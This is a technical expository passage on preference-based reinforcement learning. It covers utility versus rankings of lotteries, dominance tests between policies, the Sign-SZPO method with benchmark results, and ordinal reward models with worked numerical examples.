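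The two examples show that rewards can't represent every reasonable ordering of lotteries, but rewards can still lead to the right policy in a particular problem. With finitely many steps and options, a large enough penalty for death produces an optimal policy in the first example, and a small enough weight on comfort does in the second. The penalty needed depends on the problem. If two plans can differ in their risk of death by as little as one in a million, and the quality of recovery varies by up to one point, a penalty of just over a million points is enough. The same penalty might be too small in a hospital where the differences in risk are smaller.

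### A ranking of lotteries is a lot to ask

The ordering in this theorem covers lotteries, of which there are infinitely many. The four-day treatment has 256 possible courses, and a doctor could rank them by merge sort with at most 1,793 comparisons. But that ranking wouldn't determine her choices between lotteries.

Working backwards needs only 85 comparisons, but most of them are between lotteries, and the first day's choice is between two lotteries with 16 possible courses each. The lotteries also depend on the probabilities, so if a positive test becomes more likely, they all change and the doctor may have to compare them again. If her ranking satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, she can instead set the best course at 1 and the worst at 0, and 254 further numbers determine her choice between any two lotteries, whatever the probabilities. Without cardinal utility,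 she has more freedom in what she can prefer, but she has to make many more judgments.

### What a ranking of outcomes can settle

Judges usually compare outcomes, such as two video clips, and sometimes can't say which is better. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) defines dominance between policies based on such comparisons, without assuming hidden scores. One policy dominates another if it has the higher expected utility for every set of utilities that agrees with the judge's ranking.

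Suppose the outcomes, from best to worst, are a cure, lasting damage and death. Treatment 1 cures half of patients and leaves the other half with lasting damage. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, treatment 2 has the higher expected utility, 3.2 to 3. If death counts as −2 instead, treatment 1 has the higher expected utility, 3 to 2.8. Both sets of utilities preserve the ranking, so neither treatment dominates.

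Drago and colleagues prove that, for a complete ranking, testing whether one policy dominates another does not require checking every set of utilities. A policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach the best outcome, at least as likely to reach one of the best two, and so on down the ranking, and is strictly more likely at some point.

| Treatment | Cure | Cure or lasting damage |
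|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |

Treatment 3 dominates treatment 1, so the doctor can discard treatment 1 without knowing how bad death is compared with lasting damage. She can't choose between treatments 2 and 3 from the ranking alone. Drago and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, so both treatments are optimal. Unlike the methods that count wins, this approach doesn't put a number on how bad death is, but it may leave many policies to choose from.

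If the judge can't compare some outcomes, a policy has to pass the test for every complete ranking that fills in the gaps. With 20 outcomes, none of which can be compared with each other, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rankings. Drago and colleagues found no efficient way to run the test and conjecture that it is computationally hard.

That conjecture appears to be wrong. Testing every complete ranking amounts to checking every set of outcomes that contains all outcomes better than any of its members. The dominating policy must be at least as likely to end up in each such set. Finding the set that comes closest to violating this condition is a maximum-weight closure problem, which network-flow algorithms solve efficiently. The larger obstacle is the number of outcomes. Choosing among 25 doses at each of 13 steps, as in the sepsis data, gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ dose sequences, before counting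 how patients respond.

Scores can still represent an incomplete ranking, but each outcome needs several. One outcome is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every score, as in the rule about toxicity and tumour size. Drago and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of scores per outcome is NP-hard, and give a fast method that may use more scores than necessary.

They also look for per-step rewards whose totals come as close as possible to utilities that fit the ranking. For a complete ranking with utilities from 0 to 1, a policy trained on the rewards loses at most 2√η, where η is the sum of the squared errors. This guarantee is weak, since an η of 0.01 still allows a loss of 0.2. The utilities are also partly arbitrary, because the method picks whichever ones the rewards can match most closely.

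### Learning without assuming the Bradley-Terry curve

A less drastic step is to keep the scores but drop the assumption that the link function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning, is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes only that the probability rises smoothly with the difference in scores and is symmetric between the two sides. Its method repeats the following steps.

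1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly, in a random direction.
2. Generate batches of behaviour from the original policy and the changed one, and ask the judge which batch is better.
3. Repeat this for several pairs of batches and take a majority vote.
4. If the changed policy wins, move the parameters in that direction. If it loses, move them the opposite way.

If a small change in a random direction makes the policy worse, the opposite change usually improves it, so the method needs to know only which policy is better. If the random change is too small, the judge can't tell the policies apart, and if it is too large, the comparison is a poor guide to which small step would help. Zhang and Ying prove that with a suitable size and enough comparisons, the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, though this isn't necessarily the best policy.

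The method needs more than an ordering because its goal is still a high average score, which is why the batches matter. With one example per batch, the majority vote would have the same weakness as counting wins. Large batches require the judge to weigh failures against successes, which takes more than a ranking of single examples.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A simulated judge chose according to either the logistic curve or a straight line. Three of the other methods assumed the logistic curve, including ZPG, Zhang and Ying's earlier method, which uses the curve to estimate score differences. The table gives each method's average final score over 50 runs.

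| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Repeated DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolutionary search | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was right and lost about 390 and 250 points when the assumption was wrong, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each robot. But evolutionary search, which also assumes no curve, lost more than 400 points on Hopper with the linear judge, so some of the changes may come from how noisy each judge is and not from a wrong assumption. The reward model did badly even with the right curve. Each update used a single comparison of two examples, so the value of larger batches is untested.

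### Ratings that use only their order

Some recent reward models are called ordinal, but the name can mislead. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 for a single response. It predicts which of two responses a judge prefers by calculating the chance that a rating drawn for one is higher than a rating drawn for the other. Training raises this chance for the preferred response. Both steps use only the order of the ratings, so replacing 1 to 9 with any nine increasing numbers would not change the training.

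The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities, so it depends on distances between ratings that the comparisons didn't determine. Suppose response X certainly deserves a 5, while response Y has an even chance of a 3 or a 6. Y averages 4.5, so X gets the higher reward. If we relabelled ratings 6 to 9 as 8 to 11, the model would fit the training data exactly as well as before, but Y would average 5.5 and get the higher reward.

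In the same study, using the most likely rating as the reward, which depends only on order, lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses tied. The most likely rating can take only nine values, whereas an average can fall anywhere between 1 and 9.

Another order-only option is to say that the better response is the one more likely to get the higher rating. This avoids most ties but can produce a cycle. Suppose each of three responses has three equally likely ratings:

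- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

A gets a higher rating than B in five of the nine possible combinations. The same is true of B against C and of C against A. All three have an average rating of 5, so their rewards tie.

### A score for each item or a verdict for each pair

Anyone who trains a network to evaluate items that nobody has compared faces the same choice. If the network scores one item at a time, a developer can ignore the distances between scores, but the scores still rank pairs that the judge couldn't compare. A network that compares items in pairs can represent incomparable items if the training data mark them, but its verdicts on new pairs may not be transitive, even if every judge's answers were.

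Preference-based policy iteration avoids cycles by adding up the votes from its pairwise classifiers. This works because the list of actions is fixed, so every action is compared with the same alternatives. There is no such list of possible answers to a prompt. A developer can generate a few candidates and count each one's wins against the others, but adding or removing a candidate may then change the order of the rest. She could instead count each answer's wins against the same reference answers. That removes the cycles and makes the order of any two answers independent of the other candidates, but the number of wins is itself a score, and it depends on which reference answers she picked.
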